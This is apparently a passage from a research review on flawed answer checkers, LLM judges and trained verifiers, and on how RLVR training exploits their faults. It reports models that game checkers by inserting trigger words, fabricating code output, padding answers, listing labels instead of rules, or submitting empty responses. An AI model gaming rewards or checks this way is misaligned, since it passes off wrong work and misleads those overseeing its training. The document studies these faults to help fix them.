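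When agents really attempt the tasks, checkers often make the opposite error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study, AgentRewardBench, for the finding that rule-based checkers often reject successful runs on web tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) cites the same study and adds its own human review of all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena, including counts of false rejects in four settings that used GPT-5.5. These findings do not conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, because a checker can reject a correct answer for its unexpected phrasing and also accept an answer that copies out the whole page.

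### A pattern that looks for refusals

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of defences that protect an agent's stored memories from tampering. Some test questions asked about things that the stored conversation did not support, and the agent was supposed to decline to answer. A response to these questions counted as a success if a regular expression found a refusal phrase in it.

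An outside annotator, who did not know which defence was active, then labelled 108 of the responses. The pattern agreed with the annotator on 91 of them, or 84%:

| Verdict of the pattern | Responses labelled | Annotator agreed | Distinct texts | Annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 56 | 56 | 7 | 7 |
| Failed to decline | 52 | 35 | 16 | 13 |

All 17 errors were refusals worded in ways the pattern did not cover. The agent had repeated the same three texts, so three additions to the pattern would have removed all the errors. The 108 responses contain just 23 different texts, so they provide less evidence than 108 different texts would.

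The 84% is not an estimate of the pattern's overall accuracy, because the annotator saw nearly every response the pattern had failed (52 of 55) but only a sample of those it had passed, and all the errors were among the failed responses. The absence of false accepts is also weak evidence, since it rests on seven texts from an agent with no reason to cheat. A pattern that only looks for a phrase of refusal would accept "I don't know the exact date, but it was in May", even though that response goes on to make a claim.

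### Adding checks to a faulty arithmetic checker

Comparing two numbers is easy, but a checker for mathematics answers must first find the final answer in the response. Ray deliberately wrote a bad checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer. If the correct answer is 27, it accepts "27 looks tempting, but the final answer is 30."

Ray ran it on simple arithmetic questions, with 120 wrong and 80 correct responses in each of ten runs, and then added one check at a time:

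| Checker | Wrong answers accepted, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Takes the first number | 100 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also compares numbers with a tight tolerance | 0 |

Requiring a marked answer removed 72 of the 100 false accepts. The other 28 remained until the checker stopped accepting nearby values. The contradiction check removed none, but that result depends on the order of the steps. Reading only the marked answer already rejects many responses that mention the right number and then conclude something else. If Ray had added the contradiction check first, it might have caught some of those. The check would also help with responses that contain two conflicting marked answers, if the checker otherwise accepts either one.

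Ray then ran two symbolic checkers on 100 of the test responses, 60 wrong and 40 correct. One was math-verify. The other used SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and read only a marked final answer.

| Checker | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Responses it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy with a marked answer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |

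The SymPy checker looks better, partly because it rejected responses it could not parse. It accepted all 40 correct responses, so the 24 it could not parse were all wrong, and it rejected these 24 of the 60 wrong answers without comparing any values. No correct responses were rejected here because they were all in formats the checker could parse. In a set with more varied correct answers, the same limitation could produce false rejects, as Ray also warns.

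All ten answers that math-verify falsely accepted had the correct value but lacked the required marker, so they count as wrong only under Ray's strict format rule. Math-verify accepted none of the other 50 wrong answers.

### How quickly a search finds a passing wrong answer

Someone who can submit answers and see the verdicts can find wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts without reading its code. Ray simulated this with a fixed pool of response templates. In 94 of 100 separate trials against the faulty arithmetic checker, the search found a wrong answer that passed within two submissions, and in the other six it found one within four. It never found a wrong answer that passed the strict checker.

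These numbers are what one would expect from such a bad checker. If a share p of the templates are wrong answers that pass, and each submission is a random draw, the chance of finding at least one in q submissions is

1 − (1 − p)^q

If p is 75%, the chance of finding a wrong answer that passes is 94% after two submissions and over 99% after four. For better checkers, the same formula gives a rough estimate. If one response in six is a wrong answer that passes, 17 submissions give a 95% chance of finding one. If the share is 1 in 100, it takes 299. A student with one attempt will rarely find one by luck, but a training run that samples thousands of responses almost certainly will.

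Ray also let two simple programs learn from the checkers' verdicts. One kept the templates that scored well and altered them. The other adjusted the probability of choosing each template according to its reward. With the faulty arithmetic checker, both ended with an average reward of about 0.97, although the strict checker approved only 15% and 17% of their answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward instead, it approved 76% and 91%, so the same programs then found mostly correct answers.

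Neither program is a language model, and the experiment doesn't show how fast a real model would find the same faults. The questions were toy arithmetic, Ray put the bugs in on purpose, and the templates already contained responses designed to exploit them. The strict checker's zero is also limited evidence, because the search experiments treated that checker's verdicts as the truth. The study is good evidence that a few specific checks fix a few specific faults, but it doesn't estimate how common such faults are in the checkers that people use.

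### Correct answers in another notation

Ray's test contained only a limited range of correct formats, and both symbolic checkers accepted every correct response. Xin tested a much wider range. Xin rewrote each of 4,990 reference answers in many ways and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 3,000 of the reference answers came from existing mathematics datasets, and 2,000 were made up for the audit. Two of the checkers were versions of math-verify with different settings, one for answers in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) and one for plain expressions. The third cleaned up both strings and compared them. The fourth compared the strings, then the numerical values, and then used SymPy to test whether the expressions were equal.

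Acceptance of rewrites that keep the mathematical meaning ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is supposed to support, so the four percentages do not cover the same inputs. The figures in the audit also allow a count over all 31,266 equivalent rewrites, shown in the last column:

| Checker | Accepted, supported rewrites only | Accepted, all rewrites |
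|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up string comparison | 95.2% | 87% |
| Strings, then values, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| math-verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The string comparison loses its lead in the last column because it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2. Xin had not counted these rejections against it. The first column is the fairer measure of whether a program does what its makers promise, but the last is more useful for choosing a checker for answers that include sets and fractions.

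The two checkers that tie at 87% fail in different ways. The string comparison always returns a verdict, and its errors are rejections of correct answers. The checker that ends with SymPy returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted the rest. Better parsing would help only the SymPy checker. If a training system scores a missing verdict as zero, both failures give the model the same reward.

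In the LaTeX setting, changes to spacing and punctuation caused 93% of math-verify's rejections. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Such changes make up about half of the rewrites in the audit, which lowers the overall acceptance rate. Without them, math-verify accepted about 97% of the equivalent rewrites in the LaTeX setting. Removing final full stops and line breaks before the comparison would probably prevent most of these rejections.

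The overall percentages therefore depend on the mix of rewrites, and real models do not produce that mix. A model that always ends its answer with a full stop would be penalized more than the audit suggests, and one that never does would be penalized less. Xin ran no model and makes no claim about benchmark scores. The firmest result is that settings matter. The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so a benchmark report that names the program without its settings omits a detail that could change the score.

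The checkers differed even more when the answer was wrapped in other text. The LaTeX setting accepted 75% of answers in a box, while the string comparison accepted none. When "The answer is" preceded the answer, the string comparison and the two math-verify settings each accepted between 28% and 49% of answers.

### Off-by-one errors in large numbers

When Xin added 1 to whole-number reference answers, three of the four checkers rejected every altered answer. The fourth, which compares strings, then compares values, then uses SymPy, accepted every altered answer whose reference answer was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest.

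The cause is its tolerance of one part in 10,000. For a reference answer N, the response N + 1 has a relative error of

((N + 1) − N) / N = 1/N

which is at most 1/10,000 exactly when N is at least 10,000. The permitted error keeps growing with the answer. For a reference answer of 1,000,000, the rule accepts anything within 100 of it.

The checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers across the whole test, but this rate depends only on how many of the reference answers were large. It might be zero on a test of primary-school sums, and close to 100% on a test about counting arrangements of objects, where answers are often in the millions.

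A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals, where a difference in the fifth digit rarely matters. In a counting problem, an answer that is off by one usually comes from a mistake, such as counting a case twice. A checker can avoid accepting these wrong answers by requiring whole numbers to match exactly and applying the tolerance only where the question allows rounding.

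## What happens when a model is trained on the checker's verdict

Training a model on a checker's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker gives each of several responses to a question a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program compares each reward with the average for that question. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the checker accepts one response in four, that response scores 0.75 above the average and the other three score 0.25 below it. If it accepts all four or none, the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong answer that passes once becomes more common and then passes more often, without anyone having to design it to fool the checker. Ray's template search needed at most four submissions to find a wrong answer that passed, and a training run makes many thousands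 of submissions.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the checker's errors have nothing to do with what a response says. It accepts any wrong answer with probability a (the false accept rate) and rejects any correct answer with probability r (the false reject rate). A correct response then earns 1 − r on average, and a wrong one earns a. If a share c of the responses is correct, the expected reward is

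c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − r)c

If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate r, a response with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of a + p(1 − a − r). The constant a has no effect on training, because it raises every response's expected reward and the group average equally. The factor 1 − a − r scales the reward for correctness. With a = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the factor is 0.7, so when accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the expected reward rises from 0.38 to 0.52, a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.20. The signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. If both error rates are 0.5, the factor is zero and the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If both are higher, the factor is negative and training favours wrong answers.

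Models can learn even when many of the verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which makes the factor 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when no verdicts were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although a factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In an experiment on code by Rad and colleagues, false accepts did slightly more harm than false rejects. With a factor of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

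### Errors that the model can trigger

The formula assumes that a and r stay fixed during training. A lexical checker's errors depend on wording, which the model can change. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also any response that contains the word "density". Let f be the share of responses that contain the word, and suppose that these are right as often as the others. The expected reward is then

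f + (1 − f)c

Suppose the checker accepts every response that contains a certain word, and 2% of responses contain it. A response with the word always earns 1, while at 40% accuracy a response without it earns 0.4 on average, so training makes the word more common. The formula for random errors predicts almost no harm in this case, because the false accept rate starts at only 2%. Once 90% of responses contain the word, raising accuracy from 40% to 60% adds only 0.02 to the average reward. When all of them contain it, every response earns 1 and the model stops learning.

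Gupta and Joshi call a false accept of this kind exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied such errors by adding faults to a correct checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then measured true accuracy on 500 new questions.

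| Fault added to the checker | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions correctly, so the "python" fault left them far worse than they started. The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then worked through the sum as usual. Its accuracy improved until nearly every response earned the reward, and then stalled. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. In one example it gave −033.054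 for the sum above, when the correct answer was 79.637.

To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Before training, they measured how often each phrase occurred and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average, with zero as the average.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Quality of those responses | Correct after training |
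|---|---|---|---|
| to the result | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| add the first | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| reason step by | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| let me verify | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating those instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with poor responses, but it was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. A phrase associated with good responses is less destructive. It becomes common and stops further improvement, but the model still does the calculation.

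The damage also depends on how reliably a trigger earns the false reward. When "python" earned it 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. One possible reason is that a word with an average reward of 0.5 beats trying to solve the problem when accuracy is 20% but not once accuracy passes 50%, and the models may have passed that point before they learned to use the word. Making a checker's errors less reliable is not a general fix, since the "Certainly" fault became milder as it was rewarded less often but did not disappear in the same way.

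The same checker fault can harm one model but not another. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault involving that word had no effect on it. The same model did badly when the checker accepted near misses, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. Its accuracy stalled even at a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which Xin found in a real mathematics checker, and collapsed at larger tolerances.

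A checker's false accept rate before training poorly predicts how much it will harm the models trained on it. The researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the checker accepted them on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer false accepts at the start, but the models trained on it did worse, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side seems to push a model towards answers that are always too high or always too low, whereas accepting them on both sides leaves it close to the right answer.

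Occasionally using a correct checker helped less when the trigger replaced good work. Using one for every tenth training step recovered most of the accuracy lost to "Certainly" or to near misses. With "python", the collapse stopped only when every second step used the correct checker. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### One wrong answer accepted on many questions

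A model uses the same parameters for every question, so a reward on one question affects its answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong two-digit answer. In some runs each question had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one. A conventional test of the checker would find the same false accept rate in both cases.

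The group average explains why they can turn out differently. Suppose the checker accepts a share V of the model's responses on each question and accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of the questions. Where it accepts that answer, the answer scores 1 − V above the average. Where it rejects it, the answer scores V below. If the model gives the answer equally often on every question, the average push is

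u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A wrong answer that passes on 25% of the questions becomes more common in training while the model's overall pass rate is 10%, and less common once that rate reaches 60%. This idealized case leaves out other effects of similar size, and the researchers warn that it does not predict where training will end.

Their experiments nevertheless showed the same tendency. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer and 16% when all questions shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one. Results with a shared answer varied widely, and in the median run the figure fell slightly, to 11%. With a learning rate three times higher, which changes the model more at each step, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When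 the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a clear difference.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of fault. One removed the shared wrong answer, and the other removed an equal number of scattered ones. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so nobody could have told from the reward which repair was better.

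For a lexical checker, this suggests fixing a rule that accepts an empty response on every question before fixing a single bad entry in the answer key. However, the experiment covered only identical wrong answers. A keyword list uses the same trick on every question but with different words, and whether training spreads that trick in the same way still needs to be tested on larger models.

### Checkers that test only part of the task

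In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a reward that padding could raise, just as it can raise a keyword checker's score. To explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action, the model had to name the features that decided the outcome, such as the user's role. The researchers could calculate which features mattered, so they could score every explanation exactly, using a version of F1 that penalizes both missing and superfluous features.

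When the model was trained with a reward that gave credit for relevant features but did not penalize extra ones, the reward reached 0.974 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692, a small drop on a test of 96 cases. The model had learned to name more features, 7.4 on average instead of 6.1. Two runs trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the faulty reward kept the model from learning most of what it could have. The size of the loss varied in replications with other models and software. Random errors in reading the explanations slowed learning but did not lead the model to name extra features, as one would expect, since doing so does not exploit a random error.

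A checker can make no mistakes in what it tests and still reward the wrong thing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker ran the proposed rule and tested whether it labelled every train correctly. Some models instead listed the label of each train ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound"), which passes the check but can't be used to label a new train.

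The researchers caught these answers by renaming the trains and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. GPT-5-nano produced such lists on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and the larger GPT-5 on one. Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium and more than 80 at the highest. Models that the researchers believed had no RLVR training produced none. This comparison is weak, because OpenAI does not fully disclose its training and the models differ in many other ways.

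A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence that the checker was responsible. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the reward. With the original checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250, then diverged, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart. With renaming built into the checker, the gap stayed near zero. The task had no trigger word or deliberately planted fault, so the model learned the shortcut on its own.

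Rewards from semantic judges can fail in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. The reward came from a language model that judged whether each answer met the criteria in a rubric for that question. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

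| Judge supplying the reward | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel also consists of language models, so its verdicts can be wrong, but a separate medical benchmark supported the result. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

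Many of the judges' errors resembled those of keyword checkers. In 21% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. In another 33%, the criterion required two things and the answer included only one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

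Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics partly caused this, because they mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, and a longer answer can include more of it.

### Why the reward can't reveal accepted errors

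In all these experiments, the researchers knew about the damage because they had a second, better way of scoring the answers, which a developer who sees only the reward lacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this problem for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, true accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by 20 percentage points but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

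A more detailed training record would not help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted, because it would contain only the questions, the responses, the checker's verdicts and whatever can be calculated from them. If every accepted answer were correct in one hypothetical world and some were wrong in another, the same checker would give the model the same rewards in both. The model would then change in the same way and leave the same record. A monitoring program that uses this record would therefore raise an alarm just as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong.

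Moya and colleagues use the same argument to prove two further limits. Even if a developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no program can reliably identify them from the record alone. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because an answer that looks wrong in one world may be correct in the other.

These proofs assume that the monitor has no other information about what a correct answer looks like. A person who opens the responses and finds word lists has such information, and even a program can search for word lists. In practice, then, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers independently. The researchers used such checks to adjust training. In their experiment with a language model, the reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed that decline.

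### Faults that did little harm

When a checker accepts some wrong answers, training a model on its verdicts does not always make those errors more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write short Python programs and rewarded programs that passed a set of tests. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs passed. The other group used about a hundred additional tests per task instead. The runs were otherwise the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis before running it.

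The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others on new tasks. With 95% confidence, the loss was no more than about 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. The rest were not clearly wrong, so the stronger tests were imperfect too.

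The share of wrong programs among the responses started at its long-term level and did not grow during training. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. The wrong programs looked like real attempts at the task, and Zhang found that all 55 in the largest group were different, with no common trick. This fits the multiplication experiment, where wrong answers that passed on only one question tended to disappear or stay rare, though Li and colleagues offer that connection only as a hypothesis. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

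False rejects are usually less dangerous, because a model can often learn to give the right answer in a form that the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues trained two models with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common piece of mathematical formatting, and both models stopped using it. Their accuracies, 85.2% and 93.0%, were within half a percentage point of those reached with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put their answers in a box to satisfy a real mathematics checker.

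Adapting to the checker can still make a model worse. When the checker instead required the same formatting, OLMo ended at 84.6%, about nine points lower than with a correct checker. When it rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both behaviors restored the reward, but few people would want either model. If a checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, however the model writes it, the model cannot earn a reward by answering correctly in that subject.

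### What makes a fault dangerous

A wrong answer that the checker accepts is most dangerous when the model can easily produce it, it reliably earns the reward, and the same trick works on many questions. Progress stalls if the trick only puts a word in front of otherwise good working, but accuracy can collapse if the trick lets the model skip the working. The table applies these conditions to the faults of lexical checkers described in earlier sections. Its last column is inferred from the experiments above, none of which tested these exact faults.

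| Fault | Can the model find it? | Where it works | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts an empty response | Yes, by stopping early | Every question | Collapse |
| Credits keywords with no penalty for extras | Yes, by writing more | Most questions | Padding, and accuracy stalls |
| Accepts the right number anywhere in a list of guesses | Yes, if it can name likely answers | Questions with few plausible answers | Guessing replaces a final answer |
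| Accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000 | Yes, through ordinary mistakes | Questions with large answers | Accuracy stalls on those questions |
| One wrong reference answer | Only if it makes that mistake | One question | Little |
| Rejects a fraction followed by a full stop | Yes, by dropping the full stop | Every question with such answers | A harmless change of format |

The outcome in the first row is plausible. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a semantic judge in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit nothing.

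Models also exploit the checker more on harder tasks, because a shortcut is worth more when correct answers are rare. In the train experiment, all the models together produced 40 lists of labels on the easier half of the tasks and 458 on the harder half. A developer who tests a checker on easy questions may therefore see no exploitation until training moves on to questions the model can't yet solve.

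## Semantic judges and trained verifiers compared with word matching

None of the four comparison rules marks all five ice answers correctly, but a checker that compares meanings could. Two kinds of checker are meant to compare meanings. A semantic judge is a general language model given written grading instructions, and a trained verifier is a model trained on examples of correct verdicts.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

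A program fills in a template with the instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response. The language model then writes a reply, which often contains reasoning and ends with a verdict in an agreed form, such as a 1 or a 0. The program extracts the verdict and records it.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a prompt template to have GPT-4o label answers to mathematics problems. They told the model to review the question and the reference answer, compare the extracted answer with the reference answer, explain step by step whether the two mean the same thing, and then give a score. They also told it that it did not need to answer the question itself. Comparing two answers is usually much easier than finding one, so a fairly weak model may be able to grade a stronger one.

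In one problem, the reference answer was π/4 and the response was 45°. A rule-based checker rejected the response, but a small language model converted the degrees to radians (45 × π/180 = π/4) and accepted it. A programmer could add this conversion to the rule-based checker, but "3 hours" and "180 minutes" would need another, and so would every other pair of units.

Templates differ in what information they include. Huang and colleagues gave the untrained judges they tested only the reference answer and the extracted answer, to keep small models from overthinking. Other judges receive the question and the response but no reference answer, so they have to work out the correct answer themselves, which is much harder and produces different errors.

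A judge's score also has to be extracted from its reply. One of the judges that Khatore and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B, wrote long replies despite an instruction to output only the score. The researchers took the last number in the reply, the same rule that fails on "The answer is 15, certainly not 12." *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* describes a competition in which judges were supposed to rate answers from 0 to 100 but sometimes used a scale from 0 to 1. The organizers multiplied every rating of 1 or less by 100. This corrects the ratings given on the wrong scale, but it also turns a real rating of 1 out of 100 into full marks.

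### How a trained verifier differs

A trained verifier can receive the same inputs as a judge, but it has been fine-tuned for this one task. To make one, Huang and colleagues had a strong model write eight responses to each of 1,000 mathematics questions, and had GPT-4o decide which responses were right. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters then judged each response several times. The researchers removed duplicates and every judgement that disagreed with GPT-4o, and trained the small model on the roughly 20,000 that remained. A verifier made this way can also learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

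This verifier is generative, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A discriminative verifier outputs the verdict directly. If z stands for the reasoning, the probability that a generative verifier accepts a response is

P(accept) = Σ P(z) × P(accept given z)

where the sum covers every piece of reasoning it might write for that response. In a single run it writes only one of them, so two runs can end in different verdicts. A discriminative verifier goes from the inputs to the verdict without z, which also makes it cheaper to run.

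Written reasoning helps when checking equivalence requires calculation, as with the 45° angle. It can also make a verifier easier to mislead, because a phrase in the response can steer the reasoning towards acceptance. Huang and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to 471 problems. Across the six types of wrong answer that they report in most detail, their own generative verifier accepted between 10.6% and 35.0%, while xVerify, another group's discriminative verifier, accepted at most 1.1%. A model that they trained on the generative verifier's verdicts showed signs of exploiting them, but one trained on xVerify's verdicts did not. However, both discriminative verifiers in the test were versions of xVerify, so its training data may explain the result as well as its design.

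Some judges accept responses with no content. In the results Gupta and Joshi collect, the average acceptance rate for such responses ranges from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, both older models.

### The five ice answers under written criteria

An examiner who wants a judge to mark the ice question might write these criteria:

- Read the response as an answer to the question.
- Accept it only if it claims that ice is less dense than water, in any words.
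- Reject it if it reverses the comparison, denies it or takes it back.
- Reject words that do not add up to a claim.

| Response | How the criteria apply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It has a lower density. | The question supplies "ice" and "water" | Accept |
| Water is less dense than ice. | Reverses the comparison | Reject |
| Ice is not less dense than water. | Denies the comparison | Reject |
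| ice, water, less, dense | Makes no claim | Reject |
| Ice is less dense than water. That is false. | Takes the claim back | Reject |

Every verdict in the table depends on information that counting shared words misses, such as which substance the response calls less dense. The question in the judge's template is also needed to determine what "it" refers to in the paraphrase.

The criteria don't cover every case. Many teachers would accept "Ice is lighter than water", but others would insist on density. Unless the examiner adds a rule for this to the criteria, the judge will apply its own standard, and it may grade two students differently for the same answer in different words.

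These are the verdicts that follow if a judge applies the criteria correctly. How often real judges do so is a matter for testing.

### Measured error rates

The table below compares word matching, rules for mathematics, judges and trained verifiers. The results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on one strong model's responses to Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, and to WebInstruct-Verified, which covers science and other subjects. The checkers included math-verify, an open-source checker that Ray and Xin also examined. The last row, from Gupta and Joshi's survey, describes a model that scores mathematical solutions.

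The studies don't count errors in the same way, so each cell says what its percentage is a share of.

| Checker | Responses tested | Study | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Five systems, search questions | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | About 4% of wrong answers | About 20% of correct answers |
| Rule for boxed answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 0 of 500 responses | 52 of 500 responses (10.4%) |
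| Small language-model verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 168 of 500 responses (33.6%) | 81 of 500 responses (16.2%) |
| math-verify | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Skywork-OR1 | Huang and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2% of accepted answers | 12.3% of correct answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | As above | As above | 2.1% of accepted answers | 12.0% of correct answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as judge | As above | As above | 5.2% of accepted answers | 27.9% of correct answers |
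| The same 1.5B model, trained as a verifier | As above | As above | 4.5% of accepted answers | 13.3% of correct answers |
| xVerify, 3B version | As above | As above | 1.1% of accepted answers | 7.5% of correct answers |
| general-verifier, a trained 1.5B model | As above | As above | 2.0% of accepted answers | 4.2% of correct answers |
| math-verify | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, WebInstruct-Verified | As above | 2% of accepted answers | 53% of correct answers |
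| AceMath-7B-RM | Test sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | Gupta and Joshi, 2026 | 2.0% of wrong answers | 39.2% of correct answers |

The language-model verifier on MATH-500 did much worse than its percentages suggest. It wrongly accepted 168 of the 500 responses and wrongly rejected 81, so only about half of its verdicts were right. Since the 81 wrongly rejected responses were correct, at most 419 responses were incorrect, and the false accept rate was at least 168/419, or 40%. Likewise, at most 332 responses were correct, so the false reject rate was at least 81/332, or 24%.

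Both rates can't be that low at once. If W responses were wrong and C were correct, the two rates add up to

168/W + 81/C, with W + C = 500

The sum a + r is at least (√168 + √81)² / 500, or about 0.96, so the factor 1 − a − r, which measures how much a checker's verdicts favour correct answers in training, was at most 0.04. The strict rule had no false accepts, and it was the better reward for all four models in the study's experiments.

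The verifier probably did poorly in large part because it had no reference answer. Cai and colleagues list its inputs as the problem and the model's solution, and the verifier has only 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi cite another verifier that worked without reference answers. It accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

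Even small judges did far better when given a reference answer. But on Skywork-OR1, Qwen2.5-7B rejected about as many correct answers as math-verify did, and slightly more of the answers it accepted were wrong. The smallest DeepSeek judge rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models overthink easy comparisons. A general-purpose judge of this size, used alone, was therefore no better than a good mathematics rule. The best two trained verifiers did improve on the rule, because they rejected far fewer correct answers without accepting many more wrong ones.

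The advantage of training is clearest on difficult cases. Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers only on answers that math-verify had rejected, rightly or wrongly. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, the untrained judges recognized 49% to 59% of the correct answers in this group, compared with 78% for xVerify's 3B version and 86% for general-verifier. Wrong answers also made up a larger share of the accepted answers here, at 16% to 34% for the untrained judges and 10% for those two trained verifiers. Much of a judge's high score on a whole test may therefore come from answers that a string comparison would have matched.

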